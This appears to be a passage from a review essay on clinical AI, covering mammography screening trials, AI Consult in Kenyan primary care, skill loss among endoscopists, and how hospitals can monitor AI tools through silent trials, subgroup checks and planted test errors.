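A nurse who carefully checked every one of those alerts would have spent most of the effort on patients without sepsis, and would have had no warning for about two-thirds of the patients who had it. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it.

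### Which mammograms get a second reader

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need both. In half of the women, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, set out the rules:

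| Risk score | Radiologists | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score, then marks on suspicious spots |
| 10 | Two | The score, then marks on suspicious spots |
| Top 1% of scores | Two | The same, plus a flag and an instruction to recall the woman for tests unless the finding is obviously a false alarm |

The other women had the usual two readers without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main results. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear in both groups. Between screenings, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. That difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that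 screening with AI was not appreciably worse.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. With AI, they did 44.2% fewer readings and sent only seven more healthy women for unnecessary tests.

Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply that only about 11 fewer were found between screenings. If the two groups started with similar numbers of cancers, most of the extra 76 would otherwise have been found more than two years later, or never. Detecting a cancer could save a life if it is dangerous and caught years earlier, but leads to needless treatment if it would never have caused trouble. Many of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade early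 form, which is reassuring. But the trial was not designed to measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

### What the radiologists added

The Swedish radiologists often overruled the AI. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in its highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms. Recalling the whole group would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 who came back for tests. Some of those dismissals may have been mistakes, but missed cancers would tend to show up between screenings, and cancers found then did not increase.

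This is some of the best evidence that specialists can reject an AI's false alarms in routine work. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, radiologists did badly when the suggested ratings were wrong, but they got no feedback. The Swedish radiologists could learn from the tests on women they had recalled. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read mammograms alone.

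The trial also had radiologists read each mammogram without the AI's marks first and turn them on at the end, which resembles cognitive forcing. However, they could see the AI's risk score from the start. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias": a low score should make radiologists less inclined to raise false alarms, and a high score should make them look harder.

That bias could also lead radiologists to miss cancers. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same version of the software gave 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers a score of 10. A single radiologist would read the remaining 10% to 13% after seeing a reassuring score. The trial's overall results suggest that the benefits outweighed this risk, but they cannot separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the second readings.

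*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score is high enough, the case goes to a meeting even if neither radiologist is concerned. This keeps the three assessments independent but saves no reading time.

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, also in Sweden, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. Supporters of the handover view could fairly cite the second result, but radiologists still discussed the cases the AI flagged before recalling any women, so the AI replaced the first reading and not the final decision. The review advises against averaging such trials because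 they were designed to answer different questions.

The Swedish results come from one reading centre, one make of mammography machine and one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but did not give it to more of the cancers that surfaced between screenings. England is now testing AI-assisted screening on a larger scale, in a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not fix the immediate shortage of radiologists.

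### AI Consult: good advice that clinicians passed over

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda's AI Consult software uses a language model, GPT-4o, to check the electronic record as the clinical officer fills it in. The model reads the whole record, but it is still an add-on tool because the clinical officer makes the diagnosis and the model comments on it.

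Each time the clinical officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the model returns a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though they can reject its advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. An earlier version gave advice only when someone pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Early tests of the automatic version produced too many red warnings about missing details in patients' histories. Acknowledging one warning could also trigger another check while the clinician was still typing, which led to more warnings. To avoid alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention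 to alerts because so many are unimportant, Penda's team fixed the repeated warnings and relaxed the standard for histories, but kept red warnings for missing vital signs such as temperature.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

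After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, which can happen when patients are unevenly spread between the groups. One clinic, for example, contributed 585 patients to the group without AI and only 90 to the group with it. Neither the unadjusted nor the adjusted result shows a clear effect. The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

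Expert physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of the notes higher when clinical officers had AI Consult. The software let the officers copy its suggestions into the record, so some of this improvement may have been in the notes and not in the care. Or care may have improved, but few patients needed the improvement. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care conditions get better by themselves.

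The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (about 92%), and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Yet clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The experts judged 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified.

Clinical officers had refused the advice outright in at most 232 of the 716 responses that the experts disapproved of. In the remaining responses, at least 484, they had followed at least some of it. For instance, a clinical officer might add the missing temperature but keep the antibiotic that the alert had also questioned.

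The experts worked from records, and a clinical officer may have known that the patient could not afford a test or had already refused it. That could explain some of the 716 disagreements, but probably not most of them. The review also covered only cases in which the AI raised a red alert, so it would have missed any serious mistakes that got a green tick.

### Why an earlier study looked better

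Korom and colleagues studied AI Consult across 39,849 visits at Penda's clinics. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. All the clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care.

The two studies conflict less than these figures suggest. Korom and colleagues also found better records and no clear difference for patients. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff of Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, wrote the earlier study. Two of the researchers in the later trial hold stock options in Penda, but the expert panel that judged the trial's outcomes was independent.

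The main practical difference was the effort to get clinicians to use the tool. In the earlier study, Penda actively encouraged them, and the benefits grew once it did. The later trial added no incentives or enforcement. During the earlier study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, and Korom and colleagues think clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes that triggered the alerts. Clinicians may also have learned what to type to avoid an alert.

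Even at 35%, a clinical officer who sees 30 patients a day would get a red warning in ten or more visits, which is a lot of interruptions. Timing matters too. Penda had found that changing a plan was uncomfortable once the clinician had explained it to the patient, so a clinician can recognise good advice that arrives late and still find it easier to carry on.

### Tools that clinicians stop using

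A trial of an AI stethoscope in British general practice showed that a device clinicians have to pick up is even easier to ignore than an alert they have to click to dismiss. The stethoscope records the heart's sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds and reports whether there are signs of a weakly pumping heart, an irregular rhythm or valve disease. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 96 practices to receive training and stethoscopes and 109 to carry on as usual.

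After a year, practices with the stethoscope had diagnosed no more heart failure than practices without it (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). They had used it for 12,725 examinations among about 702,000 registered patients, or fewer than three per practice per week. At that level of use, even an excellent device could hardly have changed the overall rate.

According to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026), after 12 months 70% of the practices had stopped using the stethoscope or rarely used it. One of the researchers, quoted in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, says the device added steps to routine care and did not connect well with patients' records.

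The researchers also report that patients examined with the stethoscope were about twice as likely to get a new diagnosis of heart failure. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because doctors chose whom to examine and were likely to choose patients they already suspected of having heart trouble. Digital Health reports that two-thirds of the people the device flagged for suspected heart failure turned out not to have it. Some doctors may consider it worthwhile to send three patients for further tests to find one with heart failure, while others may stop using the stethoscope.

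High accuracy does not guarantee use either. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a four-week test of a language-model tool in a busy emergency department. Experts considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30%. The odds that a doctor would open it dropped by 28% with each extra hour on shift. If that trend held, a doctor with an even chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift would have only about a 7% chance eight hours later. Doctors are therefore least likely to use an optional tool late in a shift, when they are tired and may most need a second check.

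### Notes that read well

Note-writing tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, have the opposite problem, because clinicians are keen to use them. In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) argue that these tools change the work without removing it, since clinicians write less but have to judge whether the software's account of the conversation is complete.

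An omission can be harder to notice than an invented symptom because nothing in the draft points to it. Suppose a patient comes in about a painful knee and mentions on the way out that their chest feels tight when they climb stairs. If the draft describes the knee accurately but leaves out the chest tightness, a doctor who checks each sentence will find nothing to correct.

Small changes of meaning are also hard to spot. A doctor might say, "We could think about stopping the tablets," and the draft might record a decision to stop them. Preston and colleagues warn that such changes can cause problems for people who weren't there. A pharmacist who reads the note a week later cannot know that the doctor was only thinking aloud.

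A radiologist can look at the mammogram again, but the conversation is over by the time the doctor reviews the note. If the doctor waits until evening, they must remember that patient among perhaps 20 others. A recording would help, but replaying it would take as long as the consultation did. Clinicians are also under pressure to review quickly because the tool is supposed to save time.

Writing can also be part of deciding. A doctor writing a note may notice that the symptoms don't fit the diagnosis, and a ready-made draft removes that chance. Preston and colleagues suggest that some tools should help clinicians recall and organise information while leaving the important judgements for them to write. Their viewpoint article does not measure how many errors clinicians miss, but it gives good reasons to doubt that a clinician's signature makes these tools low-risk.

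### What one tool misses, and what several do together

The Swedish mammography AI, like the head-scan software that checks only for bleeding, covered only part of the case. It analyzed the images, but radiologists recalled 169 women in the AI group because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump.

Obvious failures are fairly easy to handle. When the Swedish software failed to analyse 342 examinations, the women got the standard reading instead. An unnoticed change in the scores would be more dangerous. The makers had set the scale so that about 10% of examinations would score 10, but only 7.2% did in the trial. If the share had fallen to 3%, more than 2,000 women in the AI group would have lost their second reader, and each radiologist would have seen only a normal-looking list of low scores.

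Hospitals may also use many tools at once, while most trials test one, and false alarms add up across tools. If five tools each raise a false alarm for 10% of patients, independently of one another, about 41% of patients will have at least one, even though each supplier could truthfully say that its own tool raises few false alarms.

Tools can also pass errors to each other. Suppose the note-writing software leaves out the tight chest, and a checker like AI Consult then reads the note. The note looks like a complete account of a painful knee, so the checker shows a green tick. The doctor has two reassuring results, but the second depends entirely on the first. This is a prediction based on how such tools work, though Penda's repeated warnings show that even the parts of a single tool can interact in ways its designers did not expect.

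### The two designs compared

*Augmentation or erosion* concludes that AI has helped clinicians with bounded detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. The conclusion about diagnosis rests on one trial with written cases, and the later trial by Everett and colleagues did find an improvement. More importantly, mammography and diagnosis trials differ in the task, the clinicians and the measure of success as well as the design. A direct test would give similar clinicians the same patients and randomly assign them to a system that works through the whole case or to tools that do parts of it. Such trials are scarce, so much of the comparison below relies on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

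| | Expert-system design | Add-on tool | What the comparison rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the overseer must know | Enough about the possible diseases to judge the diagnosis and its alternatives | Enough to judge one finding, and what the tool ignores | Mostly reasoning. The Swedish trial let only experienced radiologists read alone, so it did not test novices. |
| What checking costs | Often much of the work of diagnosing the patient. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took about 60% as long as a consultation by text. | Little for each output, but the outputs add up. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes with or without AI Consult. | Separate studies of each design, with different tasks |
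| Typical errors | A convincing but wrong account, or a question the AI never asked | False alarms, missed findings, and problems outside the tool's task | Evidence for false alarms and missed findings. The danger of unasked questions is mostly reasoning. |
| Who benefits | Potentially clinicians with no specialist nearby, who are also least able to check the answer | Clinicians who can already do the whole job and who keep using the tool | Good evidence for experienced radiologists in screening. AI Consult improved clinical officers' notes but had no clear effect on patients. The rest is reasoning. |
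| What happens when the tool fails silently | The error can shape the whole diagnosis and plan, unless the clinician has reached an independent view | The clinician is still working on the case and may find the problem anyway, unless the tool decides which patients get attention | Reasoning. The sepsis model shows that a tool in daily use can miss most cases, but not which design makes such failures easier to survive. |

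## Do clinicians keep the skills that oversight needs?

Most of the radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial were experienced, and they had presumably gained most of that experience without AI. Clinicians who use AI every day may lose the skills that such experience builds, and those who train with it may never gain them. Checking an AI's work takes skill at the task, which people keep by practising, and AI takes over some of that practice. So the longer clinicians work with an AI, the worse they may become at catching its mistakes.

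The first step has good support, because skill at the exact task seems to be the best protection against wrong advice. The last step is only partly true. When software marks possible polyps, an endoscopist (a doctor who examines the bowel with a camera) still steers the camera and judges each mark. But they get less practice at searching for unmarked polyps, the skill they need when the software misses one.

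### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and learning it wrong

*Questions on AI in education* (University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health, 2026) describes deskilling and two other risks: "never-skilling", failing to develop a skill in the first place, and "mis-skilling", learning the wrong lessons from flawed tools.

Never-skilling mainly threatens trainees. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* gives the example of a resident planning treatment for a complex fracture. Traditionally, the resident works out a plan and a senior surgeon challenges it. If an AI classifies the fracture and recommends an operation at once, the resident may get good at checking answers without learning to produce them.

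Mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career, according to *AI In Dental Education*. Suppose software often mistakes a harmless shadow on dental X-rays for decay, and a student learns to see decay there too. The student will then agree with the software every time it makes this mistake.

Researchers need a different comparison to detect each problem. Deskilling should show up as a fall in the same person's unaided performance. A trainee who never had the skill would show no such fall, so researchers have to compare that trainee with others who learned without AI. To find mis-skilling, they have to check whether people repeat the AI's particular mistakes when working alone.

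### Four endoscopy centres in Poland

Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps during colonoscopy. As part of a larger trial, the software then switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

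Before the software arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on the days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Endoscopists with higher detection rates prevent more cancers, so a lasting drop of that size would matter. But the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, and the endoscopists found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second.

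A before-and-after comparison can show that detection fell, but several things besides the software also changed:

- Workload. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Hurried endoscopists may search less thoroughly, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.
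- Patients. The second group included more men, who have more adenomas, but was slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for over a third of patients, so the groups may have differed in ways that nobody could adjust for.
- Chance highs. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, fell by 12 points. An unusually good three months tends to give way to more ordinary ones, an effect called regression to the mean.

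The drop was also much larger among the five women endoscopists, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. This pattern could reflect a local cause, such as a change in one centre's patients, as easily as a general effect of AI.

On days with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than on days without it but fewer than before their centres adopted it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look helpful in randomised trials partly because doctors get worse on the days without it. The figures would look the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas and AI raised detection by its usual modest amount. A fifth centre without AI could have helped to separate these explanations, because a similar six-point fall there over the same months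 would have made AI an unlikely cause.

*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a much larger American study that compared 42 randomly chosen Veterans Health Administration facilities that received AI detection devices with 97 control facilities, across more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Adenoma detection was significantly higher at the facilities with the devices. The control endoscopists worked at separate facilities and did not alternate between AI and no AI, so deskilling on AI-free days cannot easily explain the benefit.

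### What later studies found

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

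| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was clearly better or worse after AI than before it. The inexperienced group's apparent gain almost disappears in an analysis that allows for differences between endoscopists (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The three endoscopists with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

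The trial does not rule out some deskilling. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall seen in Poland. The measure also excludes the smallest polyps. The inexperienced endoscopists spent many months in the trial, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss caused by AI, and nobody followed a similar group who learned without it.

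Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps AI weakens the habit of searching hard, and the habit returns once clinicians stop using it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an eye-tracking study of ten British mammogram readers that shows how people can have a skill and not use it. On cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

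Timing cannot be the whole explanation, though. A Japanese study also tested endoscopists while they were still using AI on other patients, and their detection without AI did not decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre with AI in half its endoscopy rooms. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and those with low rates stayed about the same. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring but notes that the study excluded beginners and that the research team included developers of the software.

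A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a different worry, that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. They found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. But the researchers matched the patients rather than randomising them, and invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small polyps, so differences between the patients seem at least as likely an explanation.

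A large, lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists now looks less likely than it did after the Polish study alone. There is little evidence from other specialties. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight radiology residents assess 150 chest X-rays with no AI, AI on demand and built-in AI, but the study compared types of support and didn't measure unaided skill after months of use. Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, gathered 22 publications on deskilling, most of them interviews, reviews or opinion pieces. A decline is easier to see in colonoscopy than in, say, pathology, because endoscopists have a widely accepted measure of performance.

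### Skills that doctors could let go

Losing a skill is not always harmful. In a letter about the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation". When software reliably detects polyps, endoscopists may spend less effort looking for them and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding what a growth is. They compare this with using calculators and autopilot, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent or misleading. The physician Samir Grover argues that insisting on manual performance is inefficient where a safe automated solution exists, and that educators should decide which skills to keep at a safe baseline.

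People can forget long division because calculators are almost never wrong, so nobody has to check them. Clinical AI is only partly comparable, because software that detects polyps sometimes misses them. A hospital could let its doctors lose a skill if the AI's errors were rare and harmless, or if someone else could catch them, but a doctor who is responsible for catching those errors needs to keep the skill.

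AI can also teach. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Residents who learned with AI then scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The trial is too small to show that AI teaches as well as an expert, but the gap between learning with AI and studying alone is large.

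Other results are mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a scoping review, describes one study in which training with AI improved students' ability to spot hip fractures and another in which it made no significant difference to how well they read chest X-rays. The first group practised on 100 cases, and the second on 15 with a less accurate AI. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, 44 students produced better written work and contributed better to discussions when they prepared with a chatbot, but they did not remember significantly more on a later test. A supervisor who saw only the written work could easily have overestimated what they had learned.

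### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Regular practice without AI is the most popular proposal for keeping these skills. The European transplant society recommends it, and so do van de Sande and colleagues, who also want hospitals to separately audit performance with and without AI. No study has compared clinicians who get this practice with similar clinicians who don't.

The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that working without AI some of the time is enough to preserve skill. In the second period, the endoscopists did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, so if they did lose skill, one AI-free day a month would probably not have prevented the loss. In Japan, though, where colonoscopies were similarly divided between rooms with and without AI, performance stayed stable. Practice sessions might work better if doctors also learned what they had missed, for example by searching recorded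 colonoscopies in which experts had already located every polyp.

Having radiologists read each scan before they see the AI's marks, which earlier sections considered as a way to catch errors, also gives them practice on every case. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung CT studies, found that reading first added about 78 seconds per scan, though the increase could be due to chance. For a radiologist who reads 40 scans a day, that would be 52 minutes. The meta-analysis argues that reading first preserves skill, but it pooled results on detection and reading time, not on whether radiologists kept their skills over the years.

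*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic competence. This is plausible but untested, and trainees could miss more polyps in the meantime. The inexperienced Norwegians found a polyp of at least 5 mm in about eight more patients per 100 when they had AI. A trainee who did 500 colonoscopies before getting AI might therefore miss such polyps in about 38 more patients than with AI, unless a supervisor found them.

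Supervised teaching with AI has been tested in a randomised trial. *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* assigned 45 first-year residents to textbooks and medical websites, to ChatGPT alone, or to ChatGPT plus a weekly hour in which a senior doctor corrected its answers with them. All three groups had the same total study time, and the group with the senior doctor did best. That hour could plausibly guard against mis-skilling, since residents heard which of the AI's answers were wrong. But the trial had no group with a senior doctor and no AI, so the teacher may account for most of the benefit.

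### Measuring how fast skills fade

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. A good trial would randomly assign endoscopy centres to get AI immediately or after a year. Every endoscopist would search recorded colonoscopies for known polyps, without AI, at the start and after one, three, six and twelve months. Each test would use new recordings of similar difficulty, so changes in workload or patients could not make the test itself harder. The AI centres would then switch the software off and repeat the test on the first day, after a month and after three months.

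Researchers would also need to count detections in real patients, because people may search harder when they know they are being tested. To have an 80% chance of finding a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22%, they would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each group. They would need about 3,400 in each group to find a fall of three percentage points. Both figures would rise because the same endoscopists do many of the procedures.

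Trainees would need a separate comparison. Half would start with AI and half would get it after 300 colonoscopies. Once both groups had done the same number of procedures, researchers would compare their unaided performance. The test would include polyps the software is known to miss and harmless folds it tends to mark. If the trainees who started with AI made those same mistakes more often than the other group, they would have learned them from the software.

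For the experienced endoscopists, the most informative result would be how quickly their unaided detection recovered after they stopped using AI. If it fell during AI use but returned to normal within days, they had probably stopped searching as hard without losing the ability. A fall that grew month by month and took as long to reverse would suggest a real loss of skill. If detection in real patients fell just as far at the centres still waiting for AI, the cause would be a change in the patients or the workload.

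## Can hospitals detect failures that individual clinicians miss?

Even a clinician who has kept every skill sees only their own patients. Suppose a software update raises an AI tool's error rate from 5% to 10%. A doctor who uses the tool for five patients a week would get 20 results in four weeks, with an average of one error before the update and two after it. Even if the doctor learned of every error, there would be two or more in about 26% of four-week periods before the update and 61% after it. Two errors in four weeks would therefore be only weak evidence that the tool had become less accurate.

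A group of hospitals that runs the tool 4,000 times a month could have specialists check 400 randomly chosen results. The specialists would find about 20 errors on average with the old version and 40 with the new one. If the hospitals investigated whenever there were 30 or more errors, they would have a false alarm in about 2% of months and would catch the decline in its first month about 96% of the time.

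This works only if the specialists can establish the right answer, and a prediction of cancer within five years takes five years to check. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, lists questions researchers still have to answer, including how to handle late or missing outcomes and how large a change in the figures should be before a hospital acts.

### Testing before anyone relies on the tool

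The cheapest method is to run the software on the hospital's own past records before buying it. This can reveal that a tool works only where it was developed. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* gives the example of software that detected pneumonia well at its original hospital but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's physical environment. But testing on old records can also overstate a tool's accuracy. A blood sample taken at nine may not have had a result until noon, and a careless test will give the software that result at nine.

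Silent deployment avoids this problem. The software runs on current patients' data, but clinicians don't see its answers, which staff later compare with what happened. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of what happens to clinical AI after it is built. In one of them (Kwong and colleagues, 2022), a model for children with hydronephrosis (a swollen kidney) did markedly worse in its first silent trial than in earlier tests, but no child's care depended on it at the time.

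A silent trial also lets a hospital count the alerts its staff would receive, but not see how they would respond. A silent trial of AI Consult in Nairobi would have shown that its advice was mostly good, but not how rarely clinical officers followed it fully.

Hospitals also have little guidance on how to run these trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found huge variation in methods and measures of success.

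A model that performs well in testing can become less accurate later. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, notes that sepsis prediction models became dramatically less accurate in 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic changed the mix of hospital patients. Hospitals therefore have to keep comparing predictions with outcomes, which becomes harder once people act on the predictions.

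Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom will develop sepsis without early treatment. In the silent trial, 40% of the flags turn out to be right. After launch, nurses respond to the flags and prevent sepsis in 20 of those 40 patients, so only 20% of the flags now seem right and the model appears to have got worse. Poursoltan and colleagues warn about this feedback loop, and El Arab and colleagues describe a study in which monitoring that accounted for it could prevent harmful retraining. The surest way to tell whether the model has declined or treatment has prevented sepsis is to compare similar patients with and without the alerts, ideally assigned at random.

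### What overrides and edits reveal

Software can record how often clinicians reject its advice, how much of a draft they change and how long they spend on it. A jump in rejections the day after an update is a useful warning. So is a doctor approving a long discharge summary in four seconds, which is too little time to read it.

These records can't reveal errors that clinicians accept. In the heart-sound experiment, participants kept following the AI long after it had begun to fail, so a hospital that tracked only their rejections would have underestimated the decline.

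Few studies report how often clinicians override AI alerts. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a 2026 review, covered 50 studies, and only four gave override rates, which ranged from 12% to 38%. Readers can't tell whether these rates were too low or too high without knowing how often the alerts were wrong.

### Checking results by patient group

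An overall accuracy figure can hide a serious local failure. Suppose one scanner produces 160 of the 4,000 monthly images, and a new setting raises the AI's error rate on those images from 5% to 25%. Errors on that scanner rise from about eight to 40, but total errors rise only from about 200 to 232, which could look like ordinary monthly variation. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends separate checks by hospital, equipment generation and type of patient.

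The more groups a hospital checks, the more false alarms it gets. If it checks 40 groups a month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will have about two false alarms to investigate every month. Problems in small groups take longer to detect because data accumulate slowly, and staff can't check a group that the records don't identify. If a hospital doesn't record patients' first language, for example, its staff won't discover that a note-writing tool does worse with patients who speak through an interpreter.

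Hospitals often lack a baseline for accuracy too. Price cites a study of 903 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which fewer than a third came with separate accuracy figures for men and women. Without those figures, a hospital that finds a device is less accurate for one sex may be unable to tell whether the gap is new.

### Planting errors on purpose

None of these methods directly measures how many of the AI's mistakes reviewers catch. A hospital could measure this by planting mistakes. Staff would take an old scan with a known diagnosis, attach a wrong AI result and put it in a radiologist's queue under a test identity. When the radiologist signed the report, the system would reveal the test and delete the report before anyone acted on it. Airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

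If radiologists catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. The hospital can use this rate to estimate how many real errors they miss. If they also caught 140 real AI errors that month, there were probably about 200 in all, of which they missed about 60.

That estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. If radiologists catch only half of the real errors, there were 280 of them and radiologists missed 140. The planted errors should therefore come from the AI's own past mistakes. The hospital also needs to plant correct results on difficult scans, because radiologists who expect traps may start to reject good advice. The tests also take time that radiologists could spend on patients.

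According to The Regulatory Review, Price proposes a related method in which experts spot-check AI products or audit random samples of their output. Spot-checking needs no deception and covers real patients, but it is an inefficient way to study reviewers. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, a random sample of 400 finished reports will contain only about six errors that the reviewers missed.

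Researchers have used planted errors in experiments, including the trials in which physicians consulted flawed ChatGPT recommendations. El Arab and colleagues describe no hospital that uses planted errors for routine monitoring, so their value there is a guess, though a reasonable one.

### Why specialists and technical staff need each other

Gaube and colleagues suggest that domain experts judge single outputs and difficult cases, while developers watch the system's behaviour over time. Each group can see problems the other can't.

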